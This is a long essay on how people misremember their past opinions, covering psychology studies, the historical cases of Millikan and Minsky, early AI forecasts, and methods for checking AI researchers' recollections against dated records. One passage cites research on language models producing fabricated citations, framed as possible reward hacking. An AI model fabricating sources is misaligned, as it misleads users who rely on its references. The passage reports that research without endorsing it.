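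Markus (1986) covered a longer period and more subjects. He used a study of parents and their children, who were first interviewed in 1965 and again in 1973 and 1982. In 1982, participants gave their current positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women, and tried to recall what they had said in 1973. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein's summary, opinions had been fairly stable over the nine years, but people remembered them as even more stable.

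Lowenthal and Loewenstein's own survey found that voters underestimated how much their opinions would change and, afterwards, how much they had changed. In August 1996 they interviewed 219 registered voters in Pennsylvania about welfare reform, the environment and the presidential candidates, and asked how likely each opinion was to change over the next two months. They reached 163 of these voters again in October. An AI researcher who is sure her view of alignment will be the same next year may therefore be relying on the same assumption as one who is sure it was the same last year.

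They also suggest why strong feelings would make recollections less accurate. People who are worked up about an issue find it hard to imagine being calm about it, so they should remember having cared more in the past than they did. People who have calmed down should underestimate how strongly they once felt. If so, a researcher who became frightened of AI in 2023 may remember having been uneasy about it in 2018, when she had hardly thought about it. This prediction follows from Loewenstein's earlier work on emotion, and the Pennsylvania survey was not designed to test it.

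### Memories of the pandemic

In most of these studies, people had no particular reason to prefer one memory to another. The COVID-19 pandemic was different because many people who had argued about vaccines still cared, years later, about having been on the right side. In *Learning from the past?*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) summarise their research on how people remember the pandemic. In their first study, they asked Germans in 2020 how risky they thought the virus was, how they behaved, and how much they trusted government and science. At the end of 2022, the same people tried to recall their answers. The four studies in the series had 10,776 respondents in total, according to *Partial recall*, a news report from CIDRAP, an American centre for research on infectious disease.

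Vaccinated people tended to remember seeing more risk and trusting science more than they had said at the time, while unvaccinated people tended to remember seeing less risk and trusting science less. The errors were larger among people who considered their vaccination status important to their identity.

Forgetting alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because it usually pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale. The vaccinated were presumably the more worried group in 2020, so forgetting should have led them to remember less worry and the unvaccinated to remember more. Both groups erred in the opposite direction, which made them seem further apart in 2020 than they had been.

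In a follow-up study, Sprengholz and colleagues offered people a significant sum for recalling their answers correctly, and the bias shrank. They take this as further evidence that the errors were not just due to forgetting. The result suggests that some respondents could have answered more accurately from the start if they had tried harder or been less attached to the flattering answer. If so, AI researchers might describe their past views more accurately when they expect someone to look up their old posts, since they too would have a reason to be careful. But the payment did not eliminate the bias, and concern for one's reputation is a less definite incentive than money.

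People with more distorted memories also judged the politicians' handling of the pandemic more extremely, whether favorably or unfavorably. The study can't establish which came first. A false memory of having been terrified might make strict rules seem justified, or a firm opinion about the rules might distort the memory.

### Ross's theory of how people reconstruct an opinion

Most of these errors made people's opinions look more stable than they were. Ross's 1989 theory predicts this when people start from their present opinion and assume that it has hardly changed. They base that assumption on general ideas about what changes people and what doesn't. Most people assume that their political views have stayed the same over a few years unless they have a definite reason to think otherwise.

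If the opinion is a number, and the person remembers nothing of the original, the theory amounts to a subtraction:

recalled view = present view − assumed change

The error is then the actual change minus the assumed change, and dividing it by the actual change gives the shift ratio:

shift ratio = 1 − (assumed change ÷ actual change)

Suppose a researcher's median year for AGI was 2050 and is now 2040, so that it has moved ten years earlier.

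| Change she assumes | Year she recalls | Shift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 1 |
| 5 years earlier | 2045 | 0.5 |
| 10 years earlier | 2050 | 0 |
| 20 years earlier | 2060 | −1 |

Her memory is equally bad in every row. She recalls 2050 correctly in the third only because she guessed the amount of change correctly.

On this reading, the students in the spanking experiments, whose ratios were between 0.62 and 0.75, allowed for between a quarter and two-fifths of their real change. They could equally have assumed no change but had some memory of their first answer, which would also lower the ratio. Wolfe and Williams offer another explanation that doesn't need Ross's assumption. The students had just read and thought about a long text, while their first rating may have been an opinion they made up on the spot for the survey. When they tried to recall that rating, the arguments from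 the text came to mind first. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

The two explanations differ more when people expect to have changed. If only fresh arguments matter, people should still remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Under Ross's theory, people who overestimate their change should remember their past views as further from their present ones than they were. Conway and Ross tested this in 1984 by asking students to rate their study skills before a course and recall those ratings afterwards. The students remembered their ratings as lower than they had been, while students on the waiting list showed no such tendency. The course did not raise the students' grades, but they assumed it had improved their skills and so remembered starting out worse. The study tested memory of self-assessments, however, rather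 than of opinions about the world.

The evidence of exaggerated change is thinner for opinions. Lowenthal and Loewenstein say that the common belief that people grow more conservative with age leads older people to remember having been more progressive in their youth than they were. They cite Markus, who found that parents believed their views had changed more than their children believed theirs had, although there was no significant difference in actual change. But Markus's respondents as a whole underestimated their change, so the parents could have remembered more change than their children and still have remembered too little.

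### What to expect from AI researchers

Ross's theory implies two predictions about AI researchers that could be tested against dated records. Researchers who believe their views have stayed steady should understate how far they have moved, giving shift ratios above zero. Those who tell a conversion story should tend to overstate the change, giving ratios below zero. These predictions are inferred from studies of students, voters and the general public, none of which looked at AI researchers.

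The first half of the expectation has much better support than the second. Experiments and surveys over several years all support the first half, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from a course in study skills. A single researcher may also belong in both groups. If she says in an interview that she has always thought alignment was hard but that her timelines became much shorter in 2022, the theory predicts opposite errors about the two subjects.

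The errors will probably be smaller among AI researchers than among the students. Wolfe and Williams deliberately picked a subject on which their participants were uncommitted, and Dean thinks people recall long-held, strongly felt attitudes much more easily. But a researcher who has spent years defending a position is more likely to identify with it, and in the pandemic studies the people who identified most strongly with their side had the most distorted memories.

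Anyone who tests the expectation has to decide who counts as a convert before looking at the recollections. If a researcher counts as a convert because she remembers a dramatic change, the group will contain many people who exaggerate, whether or not Ross is right. It would be safer to sort researchers by something else they have said, such as a general remark in another interview about how easily they change their minds. Even then, some converts will remember accurately, because they assume they changed a great deal and they did.

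## Scientists and AI pioneers whose recollections were compared with print

Psychologists can choose a question, record the answers and decide when to ask again. Historians can only use what a scientist happened to publish, and they usually study one person at a time. But their cases can cover much longer periods than psychologists' experiments, and they involve people who had spent years on the subject.

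### Millikan and the light quantum

In 1905 Albert Einstein suggested that light can behave as if it consisted of separate packets of energy, which physicists now call photons. Part of the evidence he offered was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If he was right, the fastest electrons should have an energy of

½mv² = hν − P

Here ν is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant, and P is the energy an electron uses to escape from the metal. The American physicist Robert Millikan tested this equation and in 1916 published results that confirmed it and gave h to within about 0.5%. The Nobel committee cited this work when it gave him the 1923 prize.

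Confirming the equation did not show that light quanta exist, because the equation could hold for some other reason. According to *Einstein's Revolutionary Light-Quantum Hypothesis* (Stuewer, 2006), three prominent physicists had already derived it between 1910 and 1913 without using light quanta.

In his autobiography, published in 1950 when he was 82, Millikan wrote that as the data became clear, they "proved simply and irrefutably, I thought" that the electron takes its energy directly from the light, and they left hardly any room for an interpretation other than Einstein's. The words "I thought" make this a claim about his own past view. The historian Gerald Holton (2000), in *Millikan's struggle with theory*, checked it against what Millikan had said and published earlier. The table combines passages that Holton and Stuewer quote with a 1949 recollection that appears in *Robert Millikan,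 Japanese internment, and eugenics* (Hales, 2024).

| Year | Occasion | Millikan on Einstein's theory of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Lecture in Cleveland | A particle theory of light is "quite unthinkable" |
| 1916 | Paper on Planck's constant | The hypothesis is "bold, not to say reckless" |
| 1917 | His book *The Electron* | The theory is "untenable", and he believes Einstein has dropped it |
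| 1924 | Nobel address | Localised light quanta are "far from being established" |
| 1949 | Einstein's seventieth birthday | The equation had seemed unreasonable in 1915, because it conflicted with the interference of light |
| 1950 | Autobiography | The data had scarcely permitted any interpretation but the photon theory |

Millikan used the same label for the same idea in 1916 and 1950, so loose wording can't explain the mismatch. In 1916 he called Einstein's "semi-corpuscular theory" "wholly untenable" (quoted in Bolles, 2004, *Einstein Defiant*), and in 1950 he endorsed the "semi-corpuscular or photon theory". He also published a rival explanation in 1916, so he did not think then that the data ruled out everything except photons. According to Stuewer's summary, Millikan supposed that the metal contains oscillators of every frequency, all constantly storing energy. Light of a matching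 frequency raises some of them to a critical value, and each of these then ejects an electron.

Millikan's scepticism was reasonable. Stuewer points out that almost all physicists rejected the light quantum in 1913, mainly because wave theory explained interference and diffraction so well, and that most of them accepted it only after further experiments in 1925. Millikan was wrong about the theory, and decades later he described his earlier view inaccurately.

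Historians disagree about how innocent the error was. Holton says that Millikan "re-imagined" the history of his experiment to fit the simple story in the textbooks. He also quotes a 1998 lecture in which Stuewer said, more harshly, that Millikan had tried to hide his mistake with "a patently false account". In his 2006 paper, Stuewer supports this by pointing out that Millikan's 1906 physics textbook reproduced a photograph of the physicist J.J. Thomson from which Millikan had removed the cigarette in Thomson's hand. Altering a picture, presumably for the sake of young readers, is weak evidence that he lied about his own beliefs 44 years later.

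The 1949 recollection makes deliberate concealment less likely. Only a year before the autobiography appeared, Millikan openly said that his result had seemed unreasonable when he got it, which agrees fairly well with his papers. Hales gives two references for this recollection, one of which is page 106 of the autobiography. Holton finds the misleading passage on pages 101 and 102. If both references are right, the book contains a fairly accurate version and an inaccurate one within about five pages, which would be unlikely if Millikan were trying to hide a mistake. The inaccurate version would have a shift ratio of about 1 and the other a ratio near 0, so the autobiography's score depends on which passage is used.

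Millikan's account of what he had expected is harder to check. In his Nobel address he said that his result had come out "contrary to my own expectation", and he used nearly the same words in 1949. Holton had difficulty finding any basis for this in Millikan's experimental papers. This lack of evidence doesn't contradict Millikan, because physicists who report a successful test seldom mention that they expected it to fail.

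Others have repeated the simple story. A biographical memoir of Millikan, available online from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), credits his experiment with establishing the quantum nature of light. Readers who accept this version miss some useful evidence. A believer in photons might have been tempted to see the equation confirmed, but Millikan confirmed it while rejecting the theory it came from. Holton uses the case to argue that scientists don't always find what they believe.

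### Minsky's forecast in *Life*

In November 1970 the American magazine *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and as saying it would reach genius level a few months later. Writers on the history of AI often cite this forecast as an example of early hype.

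Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected evidence supporting his denial. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier report in their histories of the field that Minsky wrote a rebuttal when he saw the article, but Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy in 2016. Bert Raphael, who helped to run the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computer systems at the time. Yet Darrach opens his article by describing how he hurried after the robot along a corridor and watched it push a block off a platform.

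The article also contains plain errors. Darrach misspells the robot's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He claims that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

There is less evidence on Darrach's side. He wrote that he had checked the forecast with other AI researchers, and that many thought it somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years instead. If he did, he must have had a figure from Minsky, but we have only his word for these conversations too. Minsky was also known for provocative talk. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky repeated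 it three times. So Minsky may have said something like the *Life* quotation without meaning it as a forecast.

Minsky's signed writing is firmer evidence of what he believed. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Both statements are very optimistic, but they give much longer timescales than three to eight years.

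The 1967 statement also casts some doubt on Minsky's later account. In an interview published in 1997, he called the *Life* quotation "made up" and said that he had believed in "realism" at the time. By this he meant his colleague John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest endorsement of that remark by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, and the earliest similar statement by McCarthy is from 1977. A generation falls within that range, but Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced" of the shorter period, which expresses much less uncertainty. He may have grown more cautious between 1967 and 1970. If he did not, he may have remembered his outlook as more cautious than it was, even if he was right that Darrach invented the quotation.

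Journalists' quotations are weaker evidence than signed text because speakers seldom control the wording. The journalist takes notes, picks out a sentence and supplies the setting (Darrach adds that Minsky spoke with "quiet certitude"), and an editor may then shorten the result. People who sign an article choose the words, can qualify them before publication, and have to defend them afterwards. An early denial is also better evidence than a late one. If Minsky did protest as soon as he saw the article, he did so while the conversation was fresh and years before anyone could say that the forecast had failed. By the time of his 1997 interview, the conversation was long past and the forecast had failed.

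Quotations can also change as writers repeat them. In *Life*, Minsky says of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *American Heritage* (2001) quotes him as predicting in 1967 that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". He may have made the joke more than once, but the 2001 version adds a deadline that isn't in *Life*.

### The official history of the perceptron

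Fields also have accounts of their past. The perceptron was an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such networks. In the standard account, they showed that the approach had to be abandoned, and the field abandoned it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook that Muehlhauser summarises, are more careful about the mathematics. They say that *Perceptrons* proved negative results about simple networks, and that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing" as a result.

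A proof about simple networks does not imply that researchers should give up on more complicated ones, so that conclusion was an interpretation. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official history grew out of the success of symbolic AI, the rival approach that Minsky and Papert favoured. As symbolic AI became an established field, with its own funding and authorities, this history helped to justify its position. Olazaran found considerable room for different interpretations of the same results among the researchers who worked on these problems. The official history was revised after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, to fit their renewed success.

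*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993), an earlier and longer study, describes separately how the controversy ended for Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, for Bernard Widrow's group and for the group at the Stanford Research Institute. It is therefore doubtful that researchers across the field all changed their minds on a single date. An AI researcher who says that "after 1969 everybody knew neural networks were finished" may be repeating what her teachers told her.

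The participants dispute the story too. Papert (1988) complains that the standard version gives him a part in "a romantic story" that resembles a fairy tale, and admits that he is not a neutral observer. His essay is good evidence that a standard version existed by 1988. It is much weaker evidence of what he and Minsky intended in 1969, because he was writing in retrospect and his reputation was at stake.

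Olazaran's explanation, unlike those the psychologists offer for individuals, does not require anyone to misremember. The winners of a dispute write the textbooks and train the students, so a field can come to describe its past in terms of its present view.

### Were AI researchers always over-optimistic?

Many people believe that AI researchers have always expected success too soon, and they usually cite a handful of quotations as evidence. In a 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, the reviewer, apparently the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, asked what computer enthusiasts had boasted of in the past. "One example will do," he wrote, and he quoted a 1958 statement by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field.

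Some prominent researchers did expect far too much. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The British mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that could tackle the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

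Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in some other famous forecasts. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services, so he may not have been predicting human-level AI. This defence seems weaker than Muehlhauser suggests, because Simon was writing about *comparative* advantage, the economic principle that people will specialise in whatever machines are relatively least good at. That principle holds even if machines can do every job, and Simon explicitly separated what would be technically possible from what would make economic sense. In context, his forecast implies little about mass unemployment, but its technical claim is about as bold as it sounds.

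A better test is to ask many researchers the same question. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published such a survey in 1973. It asked British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
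| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Muehlhauser says 67 people were surveyed, while *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports 63 respondents.

Only about a quarter of these researchers gave the kind of forecast the period is remembered for. AI Impacts reports a median of fifty years and notes that this is longer than in most of the surveys it found from 2005 onwards, where medians of twenty to forty years were common. But respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years, so the median is partly a result of the answer choices. If the middle group's expectations were spread evenly between twenty and fifty years, the median would be about 42 years, close to the top of that later range.

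AI Impacts compares the survey with six public statements made before 1980, taken from a collection of published AI forecasts. All six gave a shorter time than the collection's median of thirty years. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the rest, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been about (½)⁶, or 1.6%. So the early public statements were unusually optimistic. The survey had about ten times as many respondents, who were much less optimistic.

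However, the survey cannot show what the field believed in 1960. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype from 1956 to 1973, so the survey came at the end of it, when some respondents may already have been disappointed. Some of the evidence about private expectations in the earlier years is itself retrospective. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had proved "harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses from this that McCarthy had been about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, but he found no forecast by McCarthy from those years to settle it.

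Some researchers were sceptical at the time. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to convince John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that progress would be faster than he expected, but they failed. When Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer could do if someone programmed it properly, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

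"Always" is even harder to defend for the years after 1973. The collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were extrapolated from computer power. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. AI researchers themselves warned of an "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, because they remembered the earlier disappointment and feared another.

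The field has also misremembered one of its critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser found that later histories gave conflicting accounts of the report, and before reading it he suspected that those who dismissed Dreyfus were right. After reading it, he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, and that AI researchers who replied had often misrepresented his arguments in ways that anyone could detect by checking the original. He cautioned that he could not know how he would have judged the report without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

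### Why the boldest forecasts survive

A collection of well-known forecasts will look more optimistic than the people who worked in the field were. Muehlhauser observes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no opinion on how soon human-level AI would arrive, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. Writers then choose which forecasts to quote. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a paper by Armstrong and two colleagues, contains five case studies, including the Dartmouth conference, Dreyfus's critique and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the discussion below Armstrong's announcement of the paper, a reader argued that if a group of experts had met in the 1960s and made very cautious claims, hardly anyone would have heard of them, and they would not have ended up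 in the paper.

Looking only at forecasts that have already failed adds another distortion, which AI Impacts explains with a hypothetical case. Here is a simpler version. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty researchers each time forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Each time, ten of them say it will take ten years, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. In 2005, someone collects all the forecasts whose date has passed:

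| Forecast | Made in total | Already failed by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 20 |
| 20 years | 30 | 10 |
| 30 years | 30 | 0 |

The average forecast was twenty years, but the average failed forecast was about thirteen. Anyone who judged these researchers only by their failed forecasts would think them more optimistic than they were, and would miss everyone who had said thirty years. Similarly, by 1992 a critic could list every optimist in Michie's survey as mistaken, while nobody could yet say whether the other respondents were right.

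The reply to the reader's objection accepted that famous predictions are a biased sample, but said that experts are overconfident even without this bias, for instance in polls at conferences. That may be so, but overconfidence and optimism are different faults. A researcher who was certain in 1972 that human-level AI was more than fifty years away could have been overconfident without being optimistic. Michie's survey can't show how common this was, because he apparently did not ask respondents how sure they were.

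## How to compare an account with the archive

Holton and Muehlhauser each chose which old texts to read and judged for themselves whether those texts agreed with the later account. Readers can look up their quotations but can't tell what either of them would have accepted as agreement before he started reading. If a checker writes down her method before she starts, other people can repeat the check and see whether they reach the same verdict.

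### Deciding what would count

Suppose a researcher says on a podcast in March 2026, "Back in 2019 I thought AGI was at least thirty years off." The checker first copies the exact words and the date from the recording, because a summary might change "at least thirty years" to "about thirty years", which is a different claim. She also notes that he said "I thought" rather than "I said", because an old post is direct evidence only of what he said.

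Before opening the archive, she writes down which records would confirm the account and which would contradict it. She might decide that a median year of 2049 or later confirms it, a median before 2040 contradicts it, and anything in between is a partial match. Other people might choose different cut-offs, but if she chooses hers after finding a median of 2043, she can set them to give the verdict she prefers. People also misdate views they really held, so she might search from 2017 to 2021 and note separately when a record from a neighbouring year fits the account better.

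Some people who grade AI forecasts say in advance what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each verdict it gives on an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Yudkowsky did something similar in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he asked readers to correct his account of what a grant-maker used to believe. He would accept evidence that people with other views had controlled substantial funding, but not forum posts by mid-level employees. Readers who think that standard is unfair can object to it before anyone collects evidence.

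The checker then has to search as hard for evidence that contradicts the account as for evidence that supports it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turns the working rules of human fact-checkers into instructions for language models, and those rules require a search for counter-evidence. In the podcast example, searching for "soon" and "this decade" would mostly turn up posts that contradict the researcher, while "decades away" would mostly turn up posts that support him. The checker should run both searches on the same sites and list every search, including those that found nothing.

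She also has to match definitions. If he wrote in 2019 that AI would do most office work by 2035, that contradicts the account only if he would have called such a system AGI. She should look for the definition he used at the time, since applying a 2026 definition to a 2019 post could create a false contradiction.

### Five verdicts and two coders

Each account then gets one of five verdicts. The last column shows what the checker might find about the podcast guest.

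| Verdict | When it applies | Example from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | The record agrees with the account within the limits set beforehand | "My median for AGI is 2052" |
| Partly matches | One part of the account is right, or the error is small | "My median for AGI is 2044" |
| Contradicts | The record and the account can't both be right | "We'll probably have AGI by 2032" |
| Not comparable | The record concerns another milestone or another kind of statement | "An AI will write a bestseller by 2030" |
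| No record | The search found nothing on the subject | Posts about computer chips only |

A finding of "no record" depends on where the checker looked. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), researchers looked up citations that language models had produced. Academic indexes don't cover American case law, so the researchers checked court cases in a legal database and recorded any they could not find there as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Similarly, a search of forum posts cannot show that a researcher never said something in a seminar.

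Two coders should judge the same file of records separately, because people often disagree about whether two statements conflict. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) had at least five people judge whether the statements in each of 698 pairs of short political statements were unrelated, consistent or inconsistent. The judges' agreement was only 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some judges accidentally saw the same pair twice and changed their answers, mostly about the kind of inconsistency.

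Those judges had an easier task than the checker in one respect. Sagimbayeva and colleagues told them to assume that one speaker had made both statements on the same day, because time and context affect what people see as inconsistent. The checker may be comparing an account with a record from ten years earlier, and the meaning of a word like "AGI" can change in that time.

With two coders, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

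kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 70 of 100 accounts, and would have agreed on 30 by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.57. Readers need the kappa from before the coders discussed their differences, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything. Kappa can be low even when the material is familiar. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.24 among people who rated forecasters' explanations on a five-point scale. The raters preferred longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Coders who read old posts could also be swayed by long, confident ones.

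Hiding the speaker's identity from coders also helps. Sagimbayeva and colleagues removed the names of people, places and parties from the statements in their study. Coders may still recognise well-known AI researchers by their style and opinions, so coders should at least state their own views. Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes his own past positions on AI before he assesses those of a prominent sceptic.

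Finally, the checker sends the verdict and the records to the researcher and asks for a reply. He may know of a post she missed or show that she misread a joke. But his reply is also a retrospective account, and he writes it knowing what the records contain. It should change the verdict only if it leads her to another record or shows that she misread one she already had. If he only says that he meant something else, she can publish that next to the verdict.

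### What each kind of record can prove

The table ranks the usual records, starting with the strongest.

| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped forecast or bet | A number for a defined event on a known date | Often gives no reasons, and may be careless |
| Signed post or article | A considered view in the writer's own words | Its author may have edited it since |
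| Comment | What the writer said at that moment in an argument | Short, and hard to follow without the rest of the thread |
| Recorded talk or interview | The exact words spoken | People speak loosely, and transcripts contain errors |
| Press quotation | That a journalist attributed the words to the speaker | The speaker seldom controls the wording |
| Another person's memory | That somebody now remembers it this way | Open to the same errors as the account |

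A bet sets a limit on how likely someone thought an event was. If a researcher stakes $100 to win $300 on AGI arriving by 2030, the bet breaks even when the chance is 100 ÷ (100 + 300), so he probably thought it was at least 25%. He may have thought it was 80% and taken the best odds on offer. People also bet small sums for fun or to make a point, and someone who expects AI to end civilisation has little reason to bet on it, since he couldn't use the winnings if he were right.

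The ranking applies when the records answer the same question equally well. A forecast of 10% by 2030 doesn't show why the forecaster thought so, but a long comment from the same week might. Weaker records are more useful when they are independent. Three newspapers that copied one quotation count as one record, as do three colleagues who have talked to each other about what they remember of a meeting.

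### Archives, edits and deletions

Authors can edit a web page without changing the date at the top, so that date doesn't prove when they wrote each sentence. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of public pages. If a copy from June 2019 contains a sentence, the sentence was public by then, and if a copy from January 2019 lacks it, the author added it between those dates. The archive saves popular pages often and obscure ones rarely or never, and its copies may leave out comments that load only when a reader clicks. Site owners can also have pages excluded.

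Revision histories are better where they exist. Wikipedia keeps nearly every version of an article and lets anyone compare them, but most personal blogs show only the latest version, and many let the owner set any publication date.

Most later edits are innocent, but they can still mislead someone checking an account. After newspapers reported that *AI 2027* confidently predicted AGI in 2027, the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword to make its uncertainty clearer. It also changed whose assumptions its forecasting website shows by default, because reporters had mistaken Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's. Anyone who judges those reporters by the current pages will think they overlooked a warning that was added after their articles appeared.

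Labelled edits cause less trouble than unlabelled ones. Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* includes a paragraph marked as an edit, which he says he wrote a day after publication. In it he predicts that the chatbot market will grow faster than 30% a year, and a checker can date that prediction to within a day. She can't date the end of the paragraph as precisely, because it is a "new edit" with no date. An undated addition is evidence only of what the author thought when he made it, and the same caution applies to the note that Yudkowsky later added to a 2007 essay.

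When someone has deleted a post, parts of it may survive as quotations in other people's replies. These quotations are weaker evidence than the post itself, since whoever replied chose which sentences to quote. Deletion alone is little evidence of motive, because people also delete old accounts for privacy or in a general clear-out. But if people delete their embarrassing forecasts more often than their good ones, the remaining records will make them look wiser than they were and make their flattering recollections look more accurate.

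### Hashes

Researchers sometimes hold views they don't want to publish. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the grant-maker said they wanted to take short timelines seriously. They asked for secrecy because they feared publicity would draw others into AI without making them see the danger. In another comment in the thread, a reader wished people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they can't make public.

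A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text with the same string. So a researcher can write down her forecast in private and post only the hash. When she publishes the text ten years later, anyone can compute its hash. If it matches the one she posted, she had the text when she posted it.

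A short text is easy to guess from its hash. If people suspect that the hidden sentence is something like "I give AGI a 40% chance by 2035", they can try every year up to 2100 with every whole percentage. A computer can check all of these sentences, fewer than 10,000, in less than a second. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the text before hashing it, but she then has to keep the string too. If she loses it, or her software changes the quotation marks in the text, she can't use the hash to prove what she wrote.

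A researcher could also cheat by posting hashes of ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Readers can guard against this by asking to see every forecast she hashed. A hash can't show that she believed the text, only that it existed. It also needs a trustworthy date, so she should post it where she can't change the date. A hash can't help check views from 2016 unless someone posted it in 2016.

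### Errors that come from converting a forecast

Even when the record is sound, a checker can introduce an error by converting a probability into a median date. The AI Futures Project reads Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast of 30% by 2040 as a median of about 2070, and his early 2020 forecast of 40% by 2040 as a median of perhaps 2050.

Someone else could convert the same forecasts by assuming that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If that yearly chance is *q*, the probability that the AI still hasn't arrived after *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a forecaster who gives probability *p* over *n* years, this must equal 1 − *p*. The median is the number of years *m* after which it equals one half. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other removes *q*:

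m = n × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 2018, *n* is 22 and *p* is 0.3, so *m* is about 42.8 years and the median is about 2061. For 2020, *n* is 20 and *p* is 0.4, so *m* is about 27.1 years and the median is about 2047.

Instead of a constant yearly chance, Kokotajlo might have assumed that AI was very unlikely to arrive at first but would become more likely each year, or that it might never arrive. The table shows what the same two forecasts imply under different assumptions.

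| Assumption | Median in 2018 | Median in early 2020 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's rough reading | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Same chance every year | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years |
| One-third probability that it never arrives, otherwise the same chance every year | 2069 | 2050 | 19 years |
| Yearly chance rises steadily from zero | 2049 | 2043 | 6 years |

The third assumption gives results close to the project's own figures, though nothing indicates that the group was making it. If "by 2040" includes the whole of 2040, the constant-chance median for 2018 moves two years later, to about 2063.

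If Kokotajlo recalled a 2018 median of 2060, he would be off by ten years under the project's reading, but by only one year if the yearly chance was constant. Given his January 2026 median of December 2030, the shift ratio would be about 0.26 under the project's reading and 0.03 with a constant yearly chance. Using the last row of the table, it would be about −0.6. The same recollection could therefore count as a pull towards his present view, as accurate recall, or as the opposite error, exaggerated change, depending on how one reads the 2018 forecast.

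The checker can avoid most of this by checking whether the recollection contradicts the record. A 30% chance by 2040 is incompatible with any median before 2040, so a recollected median of 2035 would be wrong however she converted the forecast. Medians of 2050 and 2070 are both consistent with the record, so a precise recollection in that range should count as not comparable. If Kokotajlo were willing, she could also ask him to recall the probability he gave for 2040, which needs no conversion.

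### Private beliefs and silence

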